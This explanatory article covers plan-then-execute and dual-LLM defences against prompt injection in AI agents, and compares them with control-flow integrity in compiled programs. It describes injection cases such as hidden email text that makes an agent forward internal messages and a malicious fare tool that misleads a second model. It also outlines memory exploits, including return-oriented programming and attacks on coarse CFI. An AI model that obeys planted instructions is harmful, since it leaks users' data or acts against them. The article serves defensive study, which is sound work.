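# Pre-committed plans and enforced control flow as a constraint on AI agents

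## What it means to fix an agent's control flow in advance

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a calendar, an email account or a web browser, that carries out a task over several steps. Most agents choose those steps one at a time, reading the result of each before deciding on the next. Anything the agent reads can therefore change what it does, including text that a stranger wrote to redirect it. One remedy is to have a model plan the whole task before it reads anything untrusted, and then have ordinary software run only that plan. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers protect ordinary programs by restricting them to a map of permitted steps.

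### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the usual design as implemented in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

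Suppose a user asks an agent of this kind to "send today's schedule to my boss". The agent calls the calendar, which returns the day's entries as text. The model then reads the request and the entries together and decides what to do. Normally it writes the email, but it could do something else, because the second call isn't fixed before the model reads the calendar. Other people can add calendar entries, so someone who sends an invitation for that afternoon has a chance to influence which call the model makes next.

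That influence also lasts, because each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A sentence that arrived with the first result is still in the prompt when the model makes its fortieth decision, so one bad early result can redirect everything after it. (Codex condenses very long conversations, but into a form that preserves the model's understanding of them.) *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) discusses the same design under its common name, ReAct, short for "reason and act", and describes its reasoning as continuously open to influence.

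### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately exploits that opening by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes an email with hidden text asking for a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

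Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers mostly solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He advised relying more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem, and lists defining that separation precisely as part of the work still to be done.

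Defences that rely on a model recognising injections give no guarantee, because the model can misjudge the attacker's text, and the attacker can keep rewriting it until some version gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, describes attacks that adapted to each defence and got past every detector the researchers evaluated, even when several were combined. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that these attacks had success rates above 90% against twelve published defences, and that an earlier team had beaten eight others more than half the time. OpenAI calls training models to resist injections "a hard, open problem".

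Models have become much harder to fool. On a benchmark of known attacks from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of the time within fifteen attempts. These figures depend heavily on which attacks are included. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, noted that the fifteen-attempt figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, was 2.0% in July. In September, after the reported test had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, it was 4.8%. An attacker that learns succeeds far more often than a fixed set of attacks. Given 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker got through to Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of them, or in 18 with Anthropic's extra injection detectors switched on. Anthropic calls that test deliberately permissive because the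 attacker had trained on the same scenarios, an advantage a real attacker would rarely have. However, a real attacker may target a thousand inboxes, and a 0.1% success rate would then yield about one success.

Schneier holds that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A reader replied under his post that the paper he linked to does not prove this, and that a model built differently might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The reader may well be right about future models, but with current ones the choice is between lowering the odds of a successful injection and limiting what it can do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to prefer limiting what it can do. It reports more than 20,000 attacks against nine defence configurations, in which every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke.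 When ordinary application code checked the model's answers before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The experiment tested whether secrets were kept, which is easier to check from outside than whether an agent took the right action.

### Committing to a plan

The central idea is to split the agent into a planner and an interpreter. The planner is a model that sees the user's request and a list of available tools, and writes out the steps of the task. The interpreter is ordinary software that then runs those steps. When a step reads a calendar, for example, the interpreter fetches the contents and passes them along without following any instructions in them.

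*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a request to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two tool calls: one reads today's calendar, and the other writes an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body left blank until the calendar has been read. If a calendar entry contains a planted instruction to forward the user's inbox as well, the agent can't follow it, because nothing in the calendar can add a third call to the plan. The planted text can still affect the body of the email, so the boss might receive a false schedule or a link to a fraudulent site in a message that comes from the user.

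The example separates control flow from data flow, which an ordinary agent mixes. Control flow is which operations run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is which values pass from one operation to another, including the arguments of tool calls. In the example, the calendar's text passes into the email this way. Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts execution to a control-flow graph, which is fixed in advance and maps every permitted move from one operation to the next. Martín Abadi and three colleagues described it in 2005 for ordinary programs, where the attacker corrupts a computer's memory instead of planting text in a calendar.

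An ordinary program has code from which such a map can be drawn, but an agent has no equivalent until somebody writes one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that agents do not yet have a policy that does what CFI does for programs. A committed plan provides one for a single request at a time. The plan can include branches. In the schedule task, for example, a planner could add a condition that if the calendar is empty, the agent sends a note saying that there are no meetings. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, count such conditions as part of the control flow that the planner fixes. The planner writes all the branches before the agent reads anything, although what the agent reads may still determine which of them it takes.

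Fixing the sequence of calls in advance does not by itself protect the data passed to them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post named after the paper it reviews, Willison (2025) points out that the calendar's contents might corrupt the body of the email but cannot change the recipient. The recipient is safe because the planner wrote the address into the plan, presumably having got it from somewhere an attacker could not edit. If the plan had instead said "look up my boss's address in the shared contacts document, then write to it", the sequence of calls would be just as fixed, but anyone able to edit the document could change the address.

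*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a paper about agents that remember earlier requests, describes a costlier version. A user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker has put their own account number on the invoice, the agent can carry out exactly the steps the user wanted and still send the money to the attacker, even if the invoice contains no instructions.

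Data can also take over an ordinary agent's control flow even when no one has written a command to the agent. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) considers an agent that searches the web for an installation guide. The guide arrives as data, and the agent turns it into instructions by following it. A committed plan prevents this because the guide cannot add steps, but it also prevents the agent from following a good guide, which many users would want it to do. Foerster and colleagues describe tasks like this, where untrusted material specifies the sequence of actions, as a fundamental limitation of designs that isolate the planner.

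### Three questions about a committed plan

People tend to use the word "secure" to cover three separate questions about an agent: whether outsiders can divert it, whether its plan matches what the user wanted, and whether it can still finish the job when circumstances differ from what was expected. The published guarantees mostly concern the first question, and they hold only under stated assumptions.

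In Girrens and Wang's system, a deterministic interpreter runs the plan and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. In their threat model, they trust the user's request and the deployer's setup, but assume an attacker can control a tool, including its name and description. Planners usually read tool descriptions when choosing tools, so a malicious description could change the plan before it is fixed. The condition that an agent commits to its plan "before it reads anything untrusted" therefore has to cover tool descriptions too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that planning first also does not stop an injection in the user's own prompt, which can get there when people paste in text from websites without reading all of it.

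Outsiders can interfere with an agent without adding a step to its plan. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) lists four properties that an agent needs against them. Instruction integrity means that the agent makes no tool call the user did not intend, and data flow integrity means that arguments come only from permitted sources. Tool integrity means that a tool does only what its interface declares; an email function that quietly copied every message to a third party would violate it. Judgment integrity means that the model's decision stays the same when someone adds material irrelevant to the task. The paper writes this as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J is the decision, q the request, d the data and δ the added material. The two-call plan for the schedule secures only instruction integrity. If a model formats the calendar entries for the email, a planted sentence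 can still affect how it formats them, and the plan relies on the email tool doing only what its interface declares.

A plan fixed in advance may still not match the user's wishes, even if no outsider interferes. The user who asked for "today's schedule" may have meant the meetings and not the medical appointment at four, or the planner may have picked the wrong John Doe. An interpreter will run a mistaken plan as exactly as a correct one, and would do the same for a planner that was pursuing some aim of its own. Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude alignment failures from what they defend against. Committing to a plan does allow all of it to be inspected before any step runs. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an optional verifier, either a person or another program, that inspects the plan at that point. An ordinary agent's full plan can't be inspected before it acts, because the later steps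 do not exist yet.

When the calendar service is down, or the boss has moved to another department and the address no longer works, an ordinary agent reads the error message and tries something else. An agent with a fixed plan can do so only if its plan already covers the problem. Del Rosario and colleagues consider this rigidity good for security and predictability, but a defect when the plan is flawed and the system cannot revise it. SPA's planner runs only once per request. If any check fails, the request fails, because sending the result back for another try would give hostile text a route into the planner.

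Fixing an agent's steps in advance can greatly reduce the work it completes, though the loss varies with the task and with what else the system enforces. Foerster and colleagues applied upfront planning to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, where pop-ups and half-loaded pages make the next step hard to foresee. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, their design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, while some smaller open models improved by up to 19%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with and without injections, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks when it ran without attacks and without checks on data flow. With those checks on, it completed 29.0%, mainly because the system refused plans that passed untrusted results to sensitive tools. This drop results from protecting the data and adds to the loss from fixing the steps. Letting the planner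 revise the plan partway through could recover some of the lost work, but any revision that depends on what the agent has read gives the attacker another chance to influence the plan.

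## Control-flow integrity in ordinary programs and the limits of its precision

Control-flow integrity (CFI) comes from work on programs written in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. If the programmer forgets to check the length of an input, a long one can overrun the space set aside for it and overwrite neighbouring values. Some of those values are addresses that determine which code the processor runs next, so whoever sent the input can redirect the program. CFI does not fix the mistake, but it limits where a corrupted address can lead, much as a committed plan limits what an agent can do after reading hostile text.

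### Attacks that reuse a program's own code

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) divides an attack of this kind into two tasks. The attacker must divert the program from its normal course and then make it do something useful to the attacker. In the classic version, the attacker's input overwrote a return address, which records where the program should resume when a function (a block of code that does one job) finishes. The new address pointed to machine code contained in the same input.

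Defenders blocked the second task by making each part of memory writable or executable, but never both. Input arrives in writable memory, so the processor will not run it. By 2007, Intel and AMD processors supported this rule, and Windows used it.

Attackers then turned to code the program already contained. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, which includes functions that make requests to the operating system. An attacker who controls the stack, the area of memory that holds return addresses, can call those functions with arguments they choose. Many people thought this attack was weaker than injecting code, because it seemed to allow only a fixed series of function calls with no branching, and because the library's maintainers could remove the functions attackers found most useful.

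Shacham showed that neither limit held. Return-oriented programming (ROP) chains together fragments of existing code, often two or three instructions long, that each end in a return instruction. A return takes its destination from the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack chooses which fragment runs next. Each fragment does little, such as copying one value, but Shacham combined them into building blocks for arithmetic, memory access, branching and operating-system requests, which together are enough for any computation. Deleting functions from the library doesn't help, because the attack doesn't need to call any.

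On Intel's x86 processors, fragments are especially plentiful because instructions vary in length and follow one another without gaps. Shacham compares x86 code to English printed without spaces, in which one can find "dress" inside "address" and "head" inside "the address". Similarly, a processor that starts reading one byte late can decode valid instructions that no compiler put there. Shacham's search tool found thousands of usable sequences in one version of the C library. Processors whose instructions are all the same length lack these accidental ones, but that doesn't make them safe. *Return-Oriented Programming*, a later and fuller paper, covers the same attack on SPARC, a very different processor design.

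Every fragment in such an attack is code the processor is allowed to run, so the rule about writable and executable memory does not stop the attack. However, the jumps between fragments are abnormal, and a defence can look for them.

### The 2005 scheme

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues published such a defence in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005), two years before Shacham's paper. They assumed an attacker who could change anything in the program's data memory at any time.

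Their scheme analyzes the program before it runs to compute its control-flow graph. Most jumps have a fixed destination written into the code. An attacker who can change only data cannot alter these jumps, so they need no check at runtime. The others are indirect jumps, whose destinations the program looks up as it runs. These include returns and calls through function pointers, which are stored addresses that let a program choose between functions.

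A tool then rewrites the program and marks each valid destination of an indirect jump with a numeric ID. Destinations that the same jumps can reach share an ID and form an equivalence class. The tool also inserts a short check before every indirect jump to compare the ID at the actual destination with the one expected under the graph. The jump goes ahead if the two match; otherwise the program stops immediately.

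The paper illustrates this with a program that calls a sorting routine twice, once with a "less than" function for comparing numbers and once with a "greater than" function. The routine calls either one through a function pointer, so both carry the ID 17, and the routine checks for that ID before each call. The two places in the program where the routine can return both carry the ID 55. If an attacker overwrites the pointer with the address of a function that opens a command shell, the program stops because that function doesn't carry the ID 17. If the attacker instead swaps "less than" for "greater than", the check passes and the numbers come out in the wrong order.

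The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The chosen IDs must not appear anywhere else in the code, the program must not be able to modify its own code as it runs, and it must not be able to run data as code. CFI therefore still needs non-executable memory. Abadi and colleagues warned that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities" and tried to state theirs in full. They proved, for a simplified model of a computer, that a correctly rewritten program never leaves its graph, whatever the attacker does to data memory. A separate, much simpler program verifies the rewritten code, so nobody has to trust the complicated tool that rewrote it.

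On a standard set of processor-heavy benchmarks, the protected programs took 16% longer on average. The slowdown ranged from zero to 45%, depending mostly on the program. The researchers also ran 18 test attacks against protected programs, and none succeeded. They examined well-known exploits by hand and found that CFI would have stopped nearly all of them, including those used by the Blaster and Slammer worms.

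Control-flow integrity (CFI) would not have stopped the Nimda worm, which sent text, such as web addresses, that programs parsed incorrectly. The parsing errors led the programs to launch a command shell by a route already in their own code. Abadi and colleagues said that CFI does not prevent exploits that stay within the permitted control-flow graph.

### Returns and the shadow stack

Researchers call a jump to a new place in the program a forward edge, and a return to the calling function a backward edge. Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016) found in their survey, *Control-Flow Integrity*, that every CFI scheme protects forward edges but some do not protect backward edges.

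Returns are hard to restrict precisely with a graph drawn in advance. Suppose functions A and C both call function B. The graph has to let B return to either of them, because both returns occur in normal use. An attacker can therefore have A call B and then make B return into C. Both jumps are on the graph, although no normal run contains one followed by the other. For a function used throughout the program, such as the memory allocator, the list of permitted returns can be very long.

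A shadow stack removes this freedom. Each time the program calls a function, it saves an extra copy of the return address in protected memory, and the function may return only to that address. The shadow stack can identify the one correct return because it changes with every call, whereas the graph is fixed throughout a run.

Abadi and colleagues added a shadow stack to their scheme. They kept it in a separate memory segment and relied on CFI to ensure that only the inserted code could reach it. Programs took 21% longer on average with both protections on. The compression program gzip ran 5% slower and the compiler GCC 11% slower, compared with published overheads of 729% and 1,900% for earlier protected shadow stacks on the same programs.

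In practice, many shadow stacks accept a return to any function still on the stack, not just the most recent caller. This looser check keeps a program working when it hits an error, abandons several unfinished functions at once, and resumes in an earlier one. It also lets an attacker cut some functions short, but not jump to unrelated code.

Many later designs omitted the shadow stack to reduce running time. A survey cited by Burow and colleagues found that defences that slow programs by more than 10% rarely come into wide use. Industry practitioners wanted a slowdown of less than 5%.

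### Why the graph allows too much

Forward edges pose a different problem, because the analysis has to work out before the program runs which functions each indirect call might reach. If it misses a real destination, the program will stop in normal use, so designers prefer to allow too many destinations.

In an example from Burow and colleagues, a program checks its input and then either stores the address of the function foo in a pointer and calls it, or does the same with the function bar at a separate call. The first call can only reach foo, and the second can only reach bar. Because both functions take a single integer, an analysis that groups functions by argument type allows either one at either call. An analysis that follows the order of the statements gets this case right, but every known method sometimes allows calls that can't happen.

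The 2005 implementation was fairly loose. It worked on compiled Windows programs without their source code, and it let each indirect call go to any function whose address the program used anywhere. Sharing IDs can loosen the restrictions further. If one call should reach only function m, while another should reach m or m′, the simplest labelling gives both functions the same ID, so the first call can also reach m′. Designers can avoid this by duplicating code or giving one destination several IDs, but this makes the program larger or slower.

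Later schemes gave up much more precision to be fast and to work on commercial software, which usually comes without source code. Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues examined two of these alongside the original in *Out Of Control* (2014). bin-CFI used two IDs for an entire program, and CCFIR used three, reserving one for returns into a set of security-sensitive functions. In a scheme this coarse, an indirect call can go to the start of practically any function that the program calls indirectly, and a return can go to the instruction after practically any call, so the sorting routine could return to code that had never called it.

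### Measuring precision

Designers needed a way to compare these schemes, and most adopted a measure called average indirect target reduction (AIR), introduced with bin-CFI in 2013. For a program with n indirect jumps, it is

AIR = (1/n) × Σ (1 − |T_j| / S), summed over j = 1 to n,

where T_j is the set of targets allowed at jump j, |T_j| is the size of that set, and S is the number of possible targets without protection. A program with no protection scores 0%, and the score approaches 100% as the sets shrink.

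Suppose a program has 1,000,000 possible targets and a scheme allows 10,000 of them at every jump. Each term of the sum is 1 − 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.99, so the score is 99%. The attacker can still choose from 10,000 targets at every jump, and a ROP attack needs only a few useful fragments.

Worse, the average can hide a completely unprotected jump. If a scheme restricts 99 of the same program's 100 indirect jumps to a single target each but leaves the last one unprotected, it also scores 99%, even though an attacker who controls that last jump can send it anywhere.

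High scores are also easy to get on x86 processors. A jump can land on any byte of the code, so S counts every byte, even those in the middle of an instruction. A scheme that only forbids jumps into the middle of functions therefore rules out the vast majority of targets. Burow and colleagues found that reported scores for CFI schemes are generally above 99%, so the measure is nearly useless for telling the schemes apart. They point out that even a score of 99.9% leaves 1,841 targets in a standard C library with 1.8 megabytes of code.

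They proposed scoring the equivalence classes instead, using the formula EC × (1/LC), where EC is the number of classes and LC is the size of the largest. Suppose that indirect calls in a program might reach 1,000 functions. A scheme that divides these into 10 classes of 100 scores 10/100 = 0.1, and one that divides them into 50 classes of 20 scores 50/20 = 2.5. A scheme with 99 classes of one function each and a single class of 901 scores 100/901, or about 0.11. This is barely higher than the score for ten equal classes, even though most of the classes are as small as possible, because an attacker can still redirect a call in the large class to any of its 901 functions.

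Burow and colleagues compared five open-source schemes on standard benchmarks and found that large classes of this kind were common. The MCFI scheme always had a smaller median class than the IFCC scheme, but its unusually large classes were at least as big as IFCC's largest. The researchers also recorded which targets the programs used when they ran. For six programs, including a Perl interpreter and the GCC compiler, even these records contained many unusually large sets. A perfect analysis would still have to allow all of those targets, so some of the large classes are due to how the programs work, and better analysis cannot eliminate them.

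The new score does not account for what the functions in a class do, a weakness its inventors acknowledge. Two functions may be more dangerous than fifty if one of the two can make memory executable. Burow and colleagues would have preferred to have people attack each protected program, but they found no practical way to do this consistently. *Analyzing Control Flow Integrity with LLVM-CFI* (2019) presents a later framework that reports how many call targets remain under each defence without averaging them. This removes the distortion from averaging, but a plain count also does not account for what the targets do.

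### Attacks on coarse schemes

In 2014 several teams tested what attackers could do with the targets that coarse schemes still allowed. Göktaş and colleagues noted that such schemes block more than 98% of possible targets, and asked whether the rest were enough for an attack. They modelled the rules of CCFIR, the strictest of the three schemes they examined, and looked for code fragments that an attacker could still reach, which had to begin at the start of a function or just after a call. Such fragments are harder to combine than ordinary ROP fragments because they are longer and have more unwanted side effects.

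They were still sufficient for the team to build a working exploit for Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7 that would succeed with CCFIR, non-executable memory and randomised memory addresses all in place. The exploit adapted an attack that had won a hacking competition in 2012. The components it needed were also abundant in other programs, including Firefox 24 and Microsoft Office 2013. Göktaş and colleagues still thought that coarse CFI made attacks harder, and they recommended combining it with a check made while the program runs, such as a shadow stack.

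Davi, Lehmann and colleagues similarly judged coarse CFI ineffective in *Stitching the Gadgets* (2014). Burow and colleagues conclude from this group of attacks that classes with many targets let an attacker run code and make system calls, especially when a return can go to any call site.

The following year, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues showed in *Control-Flow Bending* that a high AIR score is weak evidence of security. They wrote a tiny program with a deliberate memory error and protected it with a coarse policy stricter than several published ones. The policy cut the number of targets from 1,850,580 to 19,611, for an AIR of 99.06%, and the number of usable fragments from 128,929 to 1,462. Five of those fragments were enough to achieve every goal the researchers set, including running arbitrary code. Larger programs would give an attacker more fragments to choose from.

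Finer schemes did better, but attackers got around some of them too. Burow and colleagues describe a 2015 attack, Control Jujutsu, that exploited imprecise pointer analysis. Programmers often write software in modules so that others can extend it with plug-ins, which makes it hard for an analysis to tell which function a pointer refers to. The analysis then has to merge classes of call targets that should be separate, and the merged classes were large enough to allow arbitrary computation. Another attack from that year, counterfeit object-oriented programming, used whole C++ functions as its fragments. Each call went to the start of a genuine function, so a scheme that didn't also check the types of the objects involved would not stop it.

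### Testing a perfect graph

All of these attacks exploited some imprecision in the graph, so a precise enough graph might have stopped them. Carlini and colleagues tested this with what they called fully precise static CFI, which allows a jump from one instruction to another only if some normal run of the program makes that jump. Any stricter fixed graph would break the program. Nobody knows how to build such a fully precise graph, so the researchers instead designed attacks on real programs and then checked by hand that each indirect jump also occurred in normal use.

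The technique is called control-flow bending because the attacker bends the program's path without leaving the control-flow graph. It includes data-only attacks, which change values but follow a path that a normal run could also take, and attacks that combine permitted jumps in an order no normal run would produce.

The study covered six programs with known memory errors. The researchers first checked whether each program's real error would give an attacker control over memory despite CFI. They then assumed that the attacker could write anything to memory at one moment, and examined what the attacker could then do.

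| Program | Real error gave control of memory | Arbitrary code without a shadow stack | Arbitrary code with a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx (web server) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache (web server) | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient (file-sharing client) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf (PDF viewer) | Not reproduced | Yes | No |
| MySQL (database client) | Not reproduced | Yes | No |

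With a perfect graph but no shadow stack, an attacker who controlled memory could run arbitrary code in all six programs. Adding the shadow stack prevented this in three. The attacker could still read the program's memory in all six, and in every program except nginx could also perform their own computations with a limited set of system calls.

Without a shadow stack, the weak point was functions that a program calls from many places, such as the one that copies memory. A fixed graph has to let such a function return to any of its callers, so an attacker who can corrupt its return address can reach much of the program. A shadow stack stops this, but it does not restrict what the attacker does with functions that the program is about to call anyway. For example, Carlini and colleagues showed that even with a shadow stack in place, a single call to the standard C function for printing text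 can perform any computation if the attacker controls its arguments.

How much CFI helped depended heavily on what each program was built to do. In the nginx server, a main process starts child processes that handle requests from the internet. Only the main process launches other programs, and no path on the graph leads from the child processes' code to the code that does so. With a shadow stack, an attacker who took over a child process could therefore do only what that process normally does, and the researchers believe that launching another program from there is impossible. For Xpdf and MySQL, the "no" in the table means only that they didn't find a way.

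CFI gave smbclient almost no protection. The program sends its user's commands to a file server, so its permitted paths include everything the user could do with the files there. An attacker who controls its memory can supply different commands. Wireshark can save recordings of network traffic to a file, so such an attacker can change the file name and overwrite any file the user can write to. The researchers considered this as good as running arbitrary code, because the attacker could, for example, replace the file that lists who may log in to the computer.

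CFI was most useful in Apache, where the error let an attacker overwrite just one word of memory. On some systems, that word led to a function pointer that a ROP attack could use, but CFI left no useful target for the pointer, so the error was no longer exploitable. The paper therefore reports that powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six programs, although all six were vulnerable when the researchers assumed that an attacker controlled memory. For two of the five, that control remained an assumption because the researchers couldn't reproduce the published exploits. The results show that even the strictest fixed graph doesn't stop attacks in general, but six programs are too few to estimate how often CFI would stop an attack in practice.

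Carlini and colleagues concluded that CFI without protection for returns is not secure. They still considered CFI with a shadow stack worthwhile, because it forces attackers to tailor an exploit to each program, limits them to system calls the program can already make, and sometimes makes an error unexploitable. They advised combining it with protection for the data programs pass to powerful functions. They also wanted designers to have new schemes tested with attacks before deploying them, since many published schemes had turned out to be weak.

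### What is in use

CFI eventually became fast enough to deploy. Burow and colleagues measured several compiler-based schemes on the same hardware and found average slowdowns of about 1% to 6%, compared with 16% in 2005. Some programs that make many indirect calls slowed down considerably more.

Microsoft has offered Control Flow Guard since November 2014 and has used it in the Windows kernel since 2017. It keeps a table of valid destinations for each running program and stops the program if an indirect call goes anywhere else. The table doesn't record which call may go to which destination, so the protection is coarse. In 2019 Microsoft presented a finer version that also requires the function's type to match the type the call expects, but it has not officially released it. Control Flow Guard covers only forward edges, and it slowed programs by 2.3% on average in measurements by Burow and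 colleagues.

The open-source compiler Clang has several forward-edge schemes that check types. Most require the compiler to analyse the whole program at once, because otherwise it can't determine which functions belong in a class. The two designed for operating-system kernels don't. Google has shipped Android with a Linux kernel protected by Clang's CFI since 2018. Clang can also add a shadow stack to programs for 64-bit Arm and RISC-V processors. The GCC compiler added a compatible shadow stack for Arm in 2022, mainly for building the Linux kernel.

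Processor makers have moved some of this enforcement into hardware. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology, introduced with its Tiger Lake processors in 2020, includes a shadow stack in memory that ordinary instructions cannot write to. On each return, the processor compares the return address on the ordinary stack with the copy on the shadow stack and raises a fault if they differ. The technology also requires every indirect jump or call to land on a marker instruction. Arm has a similar feature called Branch Target Identification, and RISC-V has ratified one too.

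Abadi and colleagues had sketched marker instructions of this kind in 2005, but theirs included an ID so that the processor could tell one class of destinations from another. Intel's markers are all alike, so the hardware lets any indirect jump go to any marked location. Arm's three variants distinguish jumps from calls but not one function from another. Current processors can check returns almost exactly but forward edges only coarsely, so compilers must supply any finer distinctions.

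Compilers can do that only when the source code is available. *Efficient Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries via Arm BTI* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many schemes for software that exists only in compiled form still protect forward edges poorly because their analysis is imprecise. These schemes often slow programs significantly too. The paper's own scheme uses Arm's marker instructions.

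Some newer protection also covers part of a program's data. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) describes a method, already available in LLVM, the compiler system that includes Clang, which moves every stack variable that a program accesses through a pointer to a separate region of memory. As long as CFI also restricts function calls, attackers cannot change the return addresses, arguments or local variables that remain on the stack. A memory error can still corrupt the variables in the separate region.

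## Writing the plan before untrusted data is read

Published designs differ in how much of an agent's behavior they fix before it reads untrusted input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, each of which fixes something different in advance, and apply them to ten example applications. Their guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

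| Pattern | What it fixes | Example applications |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The menu of possible actions | File assistant, customer service chatbot |
| Plan-then-execute | The list of tool calls for one request | File assistant, database agent, email and calendar assistant |
| Code-then-execute | A whole program for one request | Email and calendar assistant, booking assistant |
| Map-reduce | A separate model for each document, and the form of its answer | File assistant, product recommender, CV screening |
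| Dual LLM | Which model reads untrusted content and which one plans | File assistant, email and calendar assistant, booking assistant, CV screening, software engineering agent |
| Context-minimisation | When the system discards the user's prompt | Customer service chatbot, medication leaflet chatbot, medical diagnosis chatbot |

### Fixed menus and fixed lists

The action-selector pattern fixes the most in advance. Developers write a menu of actions, and the model picks from it without seeing what any action returns, so text in a tool's output can't redirect it. A shop's chatbot, for example, might choose between linking to the customer's last order and opening the password settings. The customer's own message could still lead the model to choose the wrong action, but only one already on the menu. However, developers have to foresee every request. A user might ask the file assistant to find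 all tax-related PDFs, and a menu of ready-made commands loses most of the loose matching that makes a language model useful for this.

Context-minimisation addresses attacks in the user's prompt. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to extract a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The system then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply using only the query and its results. In the medical chatbot, a model summarises the patient's symptoms for a database or a doctor, and the summary could still contain hostile text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest either discarding the summary as well before the model writes its reply, or restricting the summary to fixed fields with no free text.

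With plan-then-execute, the planner chooses the calls for each request, so developers don't have to list every possibility. The two-call plan for emailing a schedule follows this pattern. The pattern suits an email and calendar assistant because the choice and order of actions there rarely need to depend on what the messages say. It suits the file assistant less well. A plan might commit to just two commands, one that searches for files and one that moves them. But if a model that has read the files then fills in the arguments, a planted instruction could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

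The database agent answers questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. Under this pattern, generated code analyses the query results and no model reads them, so text planted in the database can't influence a model. As a result, the agent loses the ability to check whether the results answer the question and try another query if they don't.

The planner in IsolateGPT, a system from 2025, writes a detailed plan, but the system keeps only the names of the tools in it. A second model then chooses each call after reading the earlier results. In *ACE*, a paper presented at a security conference in February 2026, Li, Mallick and colleagues attacked IsolateGPT using two tools that calculate ride fares, the honest MetroHail and the malicious QuickRide. In one attack, QuickRide returned a false warning that criminals were using all fare tools, and the second model gave up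 before calling MetroHail. In another, QuickRide's output made the model report an inflated MetroHail fare. IsolateGPT had approved both tools, so its list of tool names did not stop either attack.

A plan can also remove some of the agent's abilities partway through, such as sending email, and security then depends on when it does so. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compared three plans in a formal model where the language model may attempt calls that are not in the plan. A plan counts as secure if the agent leaks nothing beyond what the same plan would leak with a model that never obeys untrusted text. The first plan reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and then gives up sending. An injected call can send the secret just before that last step. The second gives up sending after reading the email but before reading the secret, which still exposes anything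 already in the agent's memory. Only the third, which gives up sending before it reads the email, is secure however the model behaves, provided that each injection is a single call. Dongol proved this with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

### The planner and the quarantined model

Many tasks require a model to read untrusted text, if only to summarise it. Willison (2023) proposed using two models for such tasks in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The planner receives the user's instructions and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

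The planner can use the quarantined model's answers without having them in its prompt. Suppose the task is to email an address listed on a web page. The planner calls the quarantined model to find the address. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the planner only that name. The planner then writes a call that sends an email to $VAR1, and the software fills in the address when the call runs. Hostile text on the page never enters the planner's prompt, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the planner cannot detect the error.

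When the system has to act on what an answer says, it can limit the answer to a form with no room for instructions, such as a number or a yes or no. The map-reduce pattern does this for large sets of documents. To collect a month's invoices, the system gives each file to a separate model, whose only output is whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file may be wrongly included, but an attacker could get the same result by writing a real invoice, and the file can't affect the others. Similarly, in CV screening, hidden text may improve a candidate's own score but can't lower a rival's.

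Strict formats work less well when the content is complicated. For the software engineering agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model convert outside documentation into a formal description of the functions it covers, with a limit on the length of each name, such as 30 characters. The planner then loses the explanations and examples that programmers usually rely on. In his review of the paper, Willison doubted that even 30 characters were safe, since an attacker might invent a function name that reads as an instruction.

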